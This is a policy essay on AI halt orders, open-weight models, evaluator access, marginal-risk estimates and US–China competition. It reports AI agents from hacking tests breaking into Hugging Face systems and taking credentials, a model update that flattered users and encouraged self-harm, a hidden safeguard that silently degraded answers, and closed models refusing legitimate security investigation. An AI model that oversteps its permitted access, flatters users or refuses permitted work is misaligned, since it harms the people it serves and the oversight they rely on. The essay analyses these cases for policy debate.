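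Anthropic justified the restriction on safety grounds, saying it feared helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It also had a commercial reason, since its terms already forbade customers from using its models to develop competing ones. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard's objection that if the aim was to slow AI development, the company with the best model should stop using it to develop AI and let everyone else have it.

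Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that other critics feared academics would no longer be able to measure the model's abilities. The concern was reasonable because safety researchers want to know how much a model can speed up AI development. A test of that ability could have triggered the hidden measure and produced a misleadingly low score. Someone comparing Fable 5 with an open model might then have published a false result despite running the experiment correctly.

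Anthropic apologised and began sending such requests openly to the weaker Opus 4.8. It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Researchers can now exclude the affected answers from their results, but they still can't measure what Fable 5 would have done.

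Visible safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. The day after Fable 5 launched, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon received a normal answer. Anthropic later wrote that it had expected the safeguards to frustrate legitimate biology users but considered the possible misuse too dangerous. A biosecurity researcher might agree with that decision and still need the full model to study the danger.

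### Access programmes and safe harbours

Developers can give selected outsiders more access than ordinary customers get. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 itself, but it also brought in external evaluators and let some of them test versions that lacked the usual training against harmful answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far Mythos 5 could automate AI research. Such access can be better than having the weights for testing a new model, because evaluators can report problems before the public gets the model, while the developer still has time to fix them. However, the developer chooses the evaluators and can decline to invite them again.

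Most researchers do not have these arrangements. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI examined access at seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found their practices inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Some researchers got no reply from access programmes and could only keep waiting or test the model anyway and risk losing their accounts. In a talk called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre of MIT said that less established researchers also worried about their chances of getting a job at these companies.

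In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect good-faith testers from being punished for their work. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that companies agree not to sue researchers who followed rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close their accounts. These protections would make research through a hosted model less risky, but they would not provide access to weights.

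Software security researchers already have some protection because the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith research under the main computer-crime law. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, introduced a similar framework for AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, organisations that adopt it commit to treating good-faith AI research as authorised and to refraining from legal action. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the idea because it profits when companies invite outside testers. The framework protects only people who test the models of companies that adopt it.

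Government evaluators are not paid by developers and can sometimes handle information that a company would not show a university. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, safeguards and general behaviour. But the institute still needs the developer's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations received access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

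A halt order can exclude these evaluators. The June order's restriction on foreign nationals made no exception for allied governments' testers. Chandler (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that Britain and the EU sought exemptions. They would not have needed to ask if the model's weights had been open.

The SAFE AI Act would go further than today's access programmes by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to examine activations and unfinished models that even an open release would not include. This would provide better information about the newest systems, but only to people the government had chosen. A university could not repeat their experiments, and secrecy rules might keep the results from the public. Evaluators might also face political pressure if their government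 wanted to keep a model available or punish its developer.

### Whether the threat of suspension discourages testing

The June order, which followed a report by Amazon's researchers, created a different risk for outside testing. Other developers could conclude that they are less likely to lose a product if they invite fewer people to look for flaws.

Suppose a developer expects a suspension to cost $200 million and thinks a public testing programme would raise the chance of one from 2 to 5 per cent. This would add $6 million to the programme's expected cost, which might be much more than the payments to testers. If attackers or competitors were likely to find the same flaws anyway, the programme might instead lower the chance of a suspension by giving the developer time to repair them.

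A halt power might also lead developers to do more confidential testing before release and less public testing later. A flaw found before launch may delay a product, but one found afterwards can force the company to withdraw it. More confidential testing could make models safer but leave independent researchers with less to do, because the developer usually decides who takes part.

Testers have their own reasons to stay quiet. A university group that reports a minor jailbreak might trigger a suspension that cuts off its access to the model, along with every other group's. Its members may also want future access or jobs from the developer. But a competitor might eagerly report a flaw and exaggerate it, because a suspension would bring it customers. Officials would then hear disproportionately from people with a commercial motive.

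Anthropic's conduct after the order does not fit the prediction that developers will invite fewer testers. It opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks in Fable 5, created a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock, and promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. But it did so while settling the dispute, and a developer that had never received an order might act differently. The refusal to let British evaluators test Mythos 5.1 came less than three months later, but Anthropic continued to work with American testers, so fear of what testers might find is not an obvious explanation.

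Supporters of halt powers argue that developers take outside findings more seriously when ignoring them could get a product halted. In July 2023 leading AI companies voluntarily pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few had kept the pledge and that leading companies' terms of service still prohibited safety research. By contrast, Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique within 18 days of the order.

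But developers have responded quickly to outsiders without being ordered to. Anthropic reversed its hidden restriction on Fable 5 within two days because researchers complained publicly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Both changes cost the companies little, and both problems were easy to explain to the public. A threat of suspension would matter more if a repair were expensive or if the public could not see the danger.

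The GPT-4o case also complicates the argument for open weights. Casper and colleagues contrast it with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have replaced everywhere if someone had found a similar fault. Outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly and report what they find without fear of losing access, but their reports may do less good.

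Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to hide flaws by giving developers a fixed time to repair most of them before officials considered an order. The FRONTIER Act would already rule out a final order over a minor jailbreak, because it would require the government to find an imminent catastrophic risk. Testers would also need legal protection when they reported a flaw to officials instead of the developer. HackerOne's framework is not enough, because a company that adopts it promises not to punish the tester but cannot promise that the government will leave the model online.

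## Whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders

Critics of halt powers also claim that an order delays defenders more than attackers, because a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group will look for another model while law-abiding defenders do without. Supporters reply that most would-be attackers have far fewer resources, and that keeping a capable model from them gives defenders time to prepare. Both arguments may be right, since they concern different attackers. Whether an order helps defenders overall depends largely on how quickly each group can find a substitute and what it would do with the model.

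### Marginal risk and the evidence in 2024

A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if Wikipedia explains it equally well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a test of marginal risk, comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. Anyone who claims that open models increase a risk should, in their view, take six steps:

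1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Show what open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of those six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not say the studies were wrong.

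They judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that find software flaws. Attackers already had such tools, no attacker was known to have used open models successfully for this purpose, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They considered the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Users had adapted open image models to depict particular people, and some of these models could run on a phone, so nobody could withdraw them.

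The 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which had a commercial interest in open models, but the second finding went against that interest. The first finding depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers had. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their test does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

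The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, also asked about marginal risk. Its *Recommendations* did not find enough evidence to conclude that restrictions on weights were appropriate at the time, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". NTIA deliberately kept the option to restrict weights, but critics of halt powers tend to cite only the first half of this finding.

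NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and intervene if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Officials might then require a licence before release or forbid developers from publishing weights, and NTIA thought export law might give them the authority. Two years later the Commerce Department used export law, though against a closed model and without published thresholds.

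NTIA also described a "policymaking runway", the time between when a closed model gains an ability and when an open model matches it. Restricting weights works best during this period. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

### What newer tests have found

Open models now take less time to catch up with closed ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, and by July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also compares the cost of an attempt at one long simulated attack, at the developers' advertised prices: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's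 model did not get as far. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

The British institute and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the leading American models 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

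In October the security firm Irregular found that the newer GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the firm's best result for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

These results make it harder to rely on the low 2024 rating, at least for attacks on poorly protected networks. But they measure what a model can do, not how much harm it adds. An estimate of marginal risk would also have to account for the tools attackers already had and the improvements defenders have made with AI since then.

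The evidence has also changed in biology. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This does not prove the models would have helped. But a developer with the same doubt can rely much less on safeguards if it publishes the model's weights.

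### Commey's calculation

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to compare how long skilled attackers and defenders take to find a substitute for a withheld model. The substitute might be a rival's model, a stolen copy or access bought through an intermediary. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate. If the rate for defenders is 0.70 a year, they wait 1/0.70 years on average, or about 17 months, and the chance that a defender still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−0.70 × *t*).

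Releasing the model gives it to everyone at once. People who would have had a substitute by then gain nothing, and the rest gain the model's full usefulness. The expected gain for each group is therefore:

usefulness × exp(−rate × time)

In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers have a rate of 0.95 and defenders have a rate of 0.70. The table shows the gains after one year if the model has a usefulness of 1 for everyone. It also includes opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a free model but would not go to much trouble to find one.

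| Group | Rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Gain from release after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | about 13 months | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | about 17 months | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0 | very long | about 1 |

Release helps defenders more than skilled attackers because more defenders would still be waiting if the model were withheld. Suppose a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets skilled attackers cause. Release then has a net benefit of about 0.11 units, before subtracting the harm that opportunistic attackers do and the loss from being unable to recall the weights. If those two together exceed about 0.11 units, it is better to withhold the model.

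This allowance is small. Opportunistic attackers gain about one unit, so even with no irreversible loss they would cancel defenders' advantage if they did 11 per cent as much harm per unit as skilled attackers. Changing the time horizon does little to help the case for release. At the same rates, the advantage is about 0.05 after three months and 0.06 after three years, and it never rises much above 0.11. It also shrinks if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's baseline sets usefulness at 1.10 for skilled attackers and 0.95 for defenders, which changes their gains to 0.43 and 0.47 respectively and reduces the advantage to about 0.05.

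Release can also help attackers more than defenders. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and skilled attackers at 0.2, so release adds 0.22 units for defenders and 0.82 for attackers. This might describe a country where companies can buy good hosted models but attackers cannot get accounts.

### Why the result supports neither side

Critics are right that withholding a model can delay defenders more than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop. If the model is equally useful to both, this happens whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. But that alone doesn't justify a release, because the harm from opportunistic misuse or an irreversible loss may outweigh what defenders gain. Supporters cannot justify an order to withhold a model just by showing that it is dangerous. If skilled attackers already have an equivalent, the order won't stop them,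 so supporters have to show that it prevents enough other harm to make up for what defenders lose.

Commey also compares four policies in a fuller analysis that includes benefits such as privacy and competition. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control and then publication with minimal restrictions. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards is best in 43.6 per cent of them, giving defenders the model first in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent.

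These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, permanent control was best in 7.7 per cent of cases. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3 per cent, almost as often as publication with safeguards. A critic or a supporter could get a favourable result by choosing the ranges.

The calculation also depends on the kind of order. For a hosted model such as Fable 5, the irreversible loss is small and the developer's filters limit opportunistic misuse. The same estimates of danger could therefore justify blocking the publication of weights but not suspending a hosted model.

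The calculation also provides little reason to withhold a model that only matches those already free to download. Opportunistic attackers and everyone else could get a substitute within minutes, so all three gains would be close to zero. The difficult cases are models well ahead of every open one.

### What nobody has measured

Commey chose the rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The lag between open and closed models would be a poor replacement for them. It shows when a comparable model became available, but some defenders cannot run one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which a small hospital is unlikely to own. A skilled attacker might also get a substitute before any open model catches up by stealing one or buying access under a false name.

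There is also no good estimate of how many people would attack only if a capable model were free, or how much harm they would do. This gap matters most because a cost of 0.11 units can change the result. For defenders, Commey lists the time between getting a model and having working protection, the extra protection from many independent users, and how often developers' safeguards block legitimate security work.

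In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) warns that restrictions may also lead people who lose access to approved models to use unsupervised ones, where nobody can see what they do. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that most countries cannot train a leading model and depend on downloaded ones. The paper accepts that downloaded weights also let users remove safeguards, and proposes monitoring through the chips that run the models.

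### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real attack in July 2026 provided some evidence about blocked security work. AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and accessed some internal datasets and login credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the public models.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the agents had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the credentials and the attackers' data never left its systems.

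The company's own account therefore confirms the critics' story, with some qualifications. The company did not name the closed models at first. According to Fortune (2026), a later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", so the refusal may not have been total. For this task, though, the weaker model was more useful because the stronger ones refused. Nobody has tested whether the closed models would have done the job better without their safeguards.

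Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. David Sacks used it to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily. He also cited one developer's figure of 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

But a safeguard Anthropic had chosen, not a government order, stopped Hugging Face from using a closed model. Fable 5 was back online by then. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

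Supporters of halt powers could accept that advice without wanting every capable model published. Commey suggests that hospitals and power companies might keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that developers might offer an emergency service for investigators whose identity they have checked. Either arrangement would have to be ready in advance, because a company under attack cannot wait days for approval. A small business with no such arrangement would still be better off with a model it could download.

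The source of the attack fits neither camp's usual argument. The agents came from OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability, which it ran with reduced safeguards. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation later traced the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. Keeping that model from the public did not prevent the attack, and a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented it either. A power over internal use, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, might have prevented it if officials had known about the danger in time.

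### Documented misuse of open models

Sexual images made without consent are the clearest example of harm from open models. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents, and the people responsible needed little money or skill. In Commey's calculation, a free model makes the greatest difference to opportunistic attackers like these. An order against a new language model would not affect the image models already in circulation, but the example shows that opportunistic misuse can be extensive.

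Most known hacking cases involve more capable attackers. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to develop malware. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations.

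These reports show that attackers find such models useful, which weakens any claim that the danger is only theoretical. They are weaker evidence about marginal risk, because the number of attacks might have grown for other reasons and state-linked groups could probably have found another model. DeepSeek also offers its models through its own servers, where it could have closed the attackers' accounts. Publishing the weights made a difference only if the attackers ran downloaded copies, which nobody could have cut off.

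### A better model earlier

Supporters can also argue that defenders need a better model before attackers get it, rather than the same model at the same time. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, write and test the repairs, and get them installed on every affected machine. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems.

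In Commey's baseline calculation, a selected defender takes about five months on average to turn access into working protection. With a one-year head start, the protection would have a 70 per cent chance of being ready before skilled attackers find a substitute. That chance would fall to about 50 per cent if an equivalent open model ended the head start after four months. In a less favourable example, where defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would give only an 11 per cent chance.

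A head start also directly protects only the organisations that get it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing left out most hospitals and volunteer software maintainers. They gain indirectly when a member finds and repairs a flaw in software they use, but not when the flaw is in their own systems. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that sends reports of flaws found with AI to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

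In biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years, a few months' head start would help defenders much less. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Supporters therefore have a better reason to withhold weights that could help make a pathogen than weights that are only good at finding software flaws.

The argument for giving defenders a better model before attackers get it supports temporarily blocking the publication of weights, which preserves the defenders' lead, but not suspending a hosted model for everyone. The June order took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing defenders while open models remained available to attackers, and the security professionals who signed the open letter objected for much the same reason. The defenders lost two weeks of a lead that may last only four to seven months. If the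 original order had included the exemption that Lutnick later granted to approved organisations, it would have avoided much of this loss.

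## Restricting open-weight models when rivals abroad release them

While Anthropic's two models were offline in June 2026, anyone could still download a strong Chinese model, and no American order could have prevented it. Critics cite such cases to argue that halt powers push AI development abroad. Weights are easy to copy across borders, but a national halt binds only the developers and hosting companies that a government can reach. If foreign developers publish models about as good as the halted ones, people will use them instead. The halt then does little for safety, and the country that imposed it loses customers and influence.

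*Model Panic*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street, uses the June order to make this argument. R Street expects developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi to use whatever is available and to avoid depending on technology that Washington can switch off. It adds that abilities spread even when a company keeps its model private. Within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, two security firms got comparable results by running several older open models in parallel. But the firms were examining the same software Mythos had, which may have been easier than searching software nobody had checked.

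The argument depends on foreign developers continuing to publish strong models, on users switching to them because of the halt, and on what the government restricts.

### Bans on release, bans on use and limits on distillation

A ban on domestic releases would forbid American companies to publish the weights of models above some level of ability. The government could enforce it fairly easily, because few companies can train such models and officials know who they are. The displacement argument is strongest against this policy, since Moonshot and Z.AI could keep publishing their weights.

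A ban on using foreign models would bar American companies or agencies from running a model such as Kimi K3, which would shield American developers from competition. Brookings, a Washington think tank, compares such a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices. Brookings also expects a ban to weaken the incentive to innovate and to invite retaliation.

Limits on distillation would aim to stop developers from training a model on a rival's answers without permission, while leaving people free to publish and download weights. Officials could sanction violators, and the rival could close their accounts. The Atlantic Council points out that distillation is not always theft, because the term also covers ordinary uses of one model's outputs to train another. It suggests enforcing the rules against false credentials and stolen trade secrets instead of banning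 a whole class of models.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The Trump administration had already come close to putting the Chinese developer DeepSeek on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. It held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for American open models, warned on 12 July 2026 that such models might have six months left. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) cited reports that White House officials were discussing an executive order on open models. Lambert thought the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He also complained that people were using the dispute over distillation to support a ban, although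 the two problems call for different policies.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 four days later (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that within a week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3. By 24 July the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

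The claim that Moonshot had copied Fable 5 was open to doubt. Fable 5 had been public for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, and several people told the technology blog Techdirt (2026) that they did not see how Moonshot could have copied it that quickly. K3 probably did not get most of its ability from Fable 5, but Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers late in training or distilled an older model.

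### The letter of 24 July

Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on the day of Uren's prediction. It argues that American AI leadership will depend on how widely factories, hospitals and small businesses use AI, not on a single frontier model. Open weights let these users adapt a model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which supports most of the internet.

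The letter makes the displacement argument in only part of one sentence, warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". It offers no evidence and does not mention China. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. This is a reason to publish most models, but it leaves open what a government should do about one that turns out to be too dangerous.

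The Microsoft letter began with 25 signatories on 24 July. The list roughly doubled within a day, and Nvidia's copy had 77 names on 28 July, according to ComplexDiscovery. By 2 August the letter had 235, as Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development*. A later August version had more than 270, including Lambert's newsletter company.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter during the first weekend. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's doubts about open models, so a signature may be weak evidence of a company's policy. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that financial interests are a better guide. OpenAI and Anthropic both earned their revenue from closed models and were preparing to sell shares to the public.

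### Anthropic's reply and Techdirt's objection

Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the weights are public, and Amodei thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

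Amodei therefore asked for tighter controls on chips and action against "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation needs much less computing than training a model from scratch, so it helps Chinese developers get around the limits on chips. Amodei thought it could bring them within a few months of the leading American models but not ahead of them. He treated misuse by criminals and terrorists as a separate danger and wanted mandatory tests to address it.

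Techdirt objected that such tests would find dangerous abilities however a developer had produced them, so a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hurt Anthropic's cheaper competitors. Techdirt also feared that mandatory testing would become a formality that only large companies could afford, though Amodei had welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and universities.

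The objection about distillation is sound on misuse, but it doesn't address Amodei's other aim, which is to keep China's government from catching up. Someone who shares that aim has a reason to support the crackdown, though they might still ask why the government should carry it out. Lambert had raised this point two weeks earlier, writing that if Anthropic's technology was as powerful as it claimed, the company should be able to secure its own service. He called Anthropic's campaign regulatory capture, since a ban on the Chinese developers it accused would make its own products much more secure commercially.

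Anthropic and the signatories disagreed less about distillation than it seemed. In the letter, the signatories also accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. Amodei endorsed that wording and disagreed mainly with the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

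### What Washington did by December

The US government did not ban Chinese open models from the American market. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government also had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation. The administration's voluntary safety reviews leave out open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

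Members of Congress focused on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon ban models from a list of Chinese companies, along with any model substantially derived from those models by fine-tuning or distillation. Neither was law when Zhou wrote. If they pass, a start-up that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers might remove Alibaba's Qwen from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions. A third bill, which had advanced by early September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

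Anthropic meanwhile did much of what Lambert had told it to do. In October it announced that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and made its models' reasoning harder to extract. It said the measures had cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent, but admitted that they cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate users. It also asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers would otherwise move to less protected services. David Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to intervene.

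The Commerce Department's main step was a rule, issued on 16 November, to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in foreign data centres. The rule, which took effect three days later, limits the computing available for training but does not restrict publishing or downloading weights.

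Lambert's forecast had therefore not come true by early December, about five weeks before its six months ended. Kimi K3 had probably passed the level at which he expected the government to act, at least in hacking, where it clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American test. Amazon and Mistral also kept publishing weights. Lambert was closer when he said that the executive order under discussion would probably affect only Chinese models and government use. The bills on federal purchasing have roughly that scope.

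The threat may have been real even though the forecast failed. Lambert had urged companies outside the leading laboratories to form a coalition, and the July letter may have helped change officials' minds.

### Where the strongest open models come from

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so critics are right that an American ban on domestic releases would leave the best ones available. American companies have been trying to catch up. Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open model, with 501 billion parameters, in October.

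But Chinese developers depend partly on American chips and models. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

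These delays weaken the displacement argument, because the American government can influence how soon a foreign substitute appears. A halt on American releases would displace less development if chip controls also slowed foreign competitors. But so far the controls have not stopped Chinese releases. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters as the planned GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two or three trillion parameters.

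China's government might also reduce the supply of open-weight models. Uren reported in July that it was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including these models. R Street argues that this makes American open models more important, because they might become the only ones that neither government controls. But Chinese restrictions would also make an American halt more effective, because fewer foreign models would be available to replace those it stopped.

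### Whether the June order sent users to Chinese models

Use of Chinese models was rising before the June order. Chinese companies accounted for more than half of use on OpenRouter by June, up from about 2 per cent in mid-2025, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). Comparing the weeks before and after 12 June can help show whether the order added to this rise. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives each company's weekly share of OpenRouter traffic. The last column is the sum of its figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.AI.

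| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | Z.AI | Five Chinese companies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.AI took most of the share Anthropic lost. But the Chinese companies' combined share hardly changed. Z.AI's gain was smaller than the losses of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent, so many users may have moved from one Chinese model to another. Z.AI had also just launched GLM-5.2, which would have attracted users anyway. The table's zeros are slightly off, because the same source's daily figures show an older Z.AI model with nearly 2 per cent of traffic in the first week. Including it would make the Chinese companies' later share look slightly worse.

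Chinese models still carried more than 60 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in July, after Fable 5 had returned, according to *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026). If the order had caused a large temporary switch to Chinese models, their share should have risen in June and fallen in July, but the figures show neither.

Price better explains the long rise. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50 (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The saving per task can be smaller because some cheap models produce more text. GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so one-sixth the price per token would cut the cost of a task by only 56 per cent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) reports that some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money. It also finds that many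 users keep paying several times the price of an open model, which suggests that switching has costs of its own.

However, the June order was a limited test of displacement because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few companies had built products on it. A long suspension of an established model could drive away many more users. OpenRouter's traffic also does not show what governments or large companies are planning. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon quotes, expected them to reconsider their dependence on American models because the order had restricted access by nationality. Such decisions could take years to affect the traffic data.

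### Enforcing a ban on downloads

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the government could enforce a ban on dangerous open models. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. A banned model would still be available on the dark web, but ordinary companies would not want to get it there. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, which governments consider worthwhile even though some criminals still get guns.

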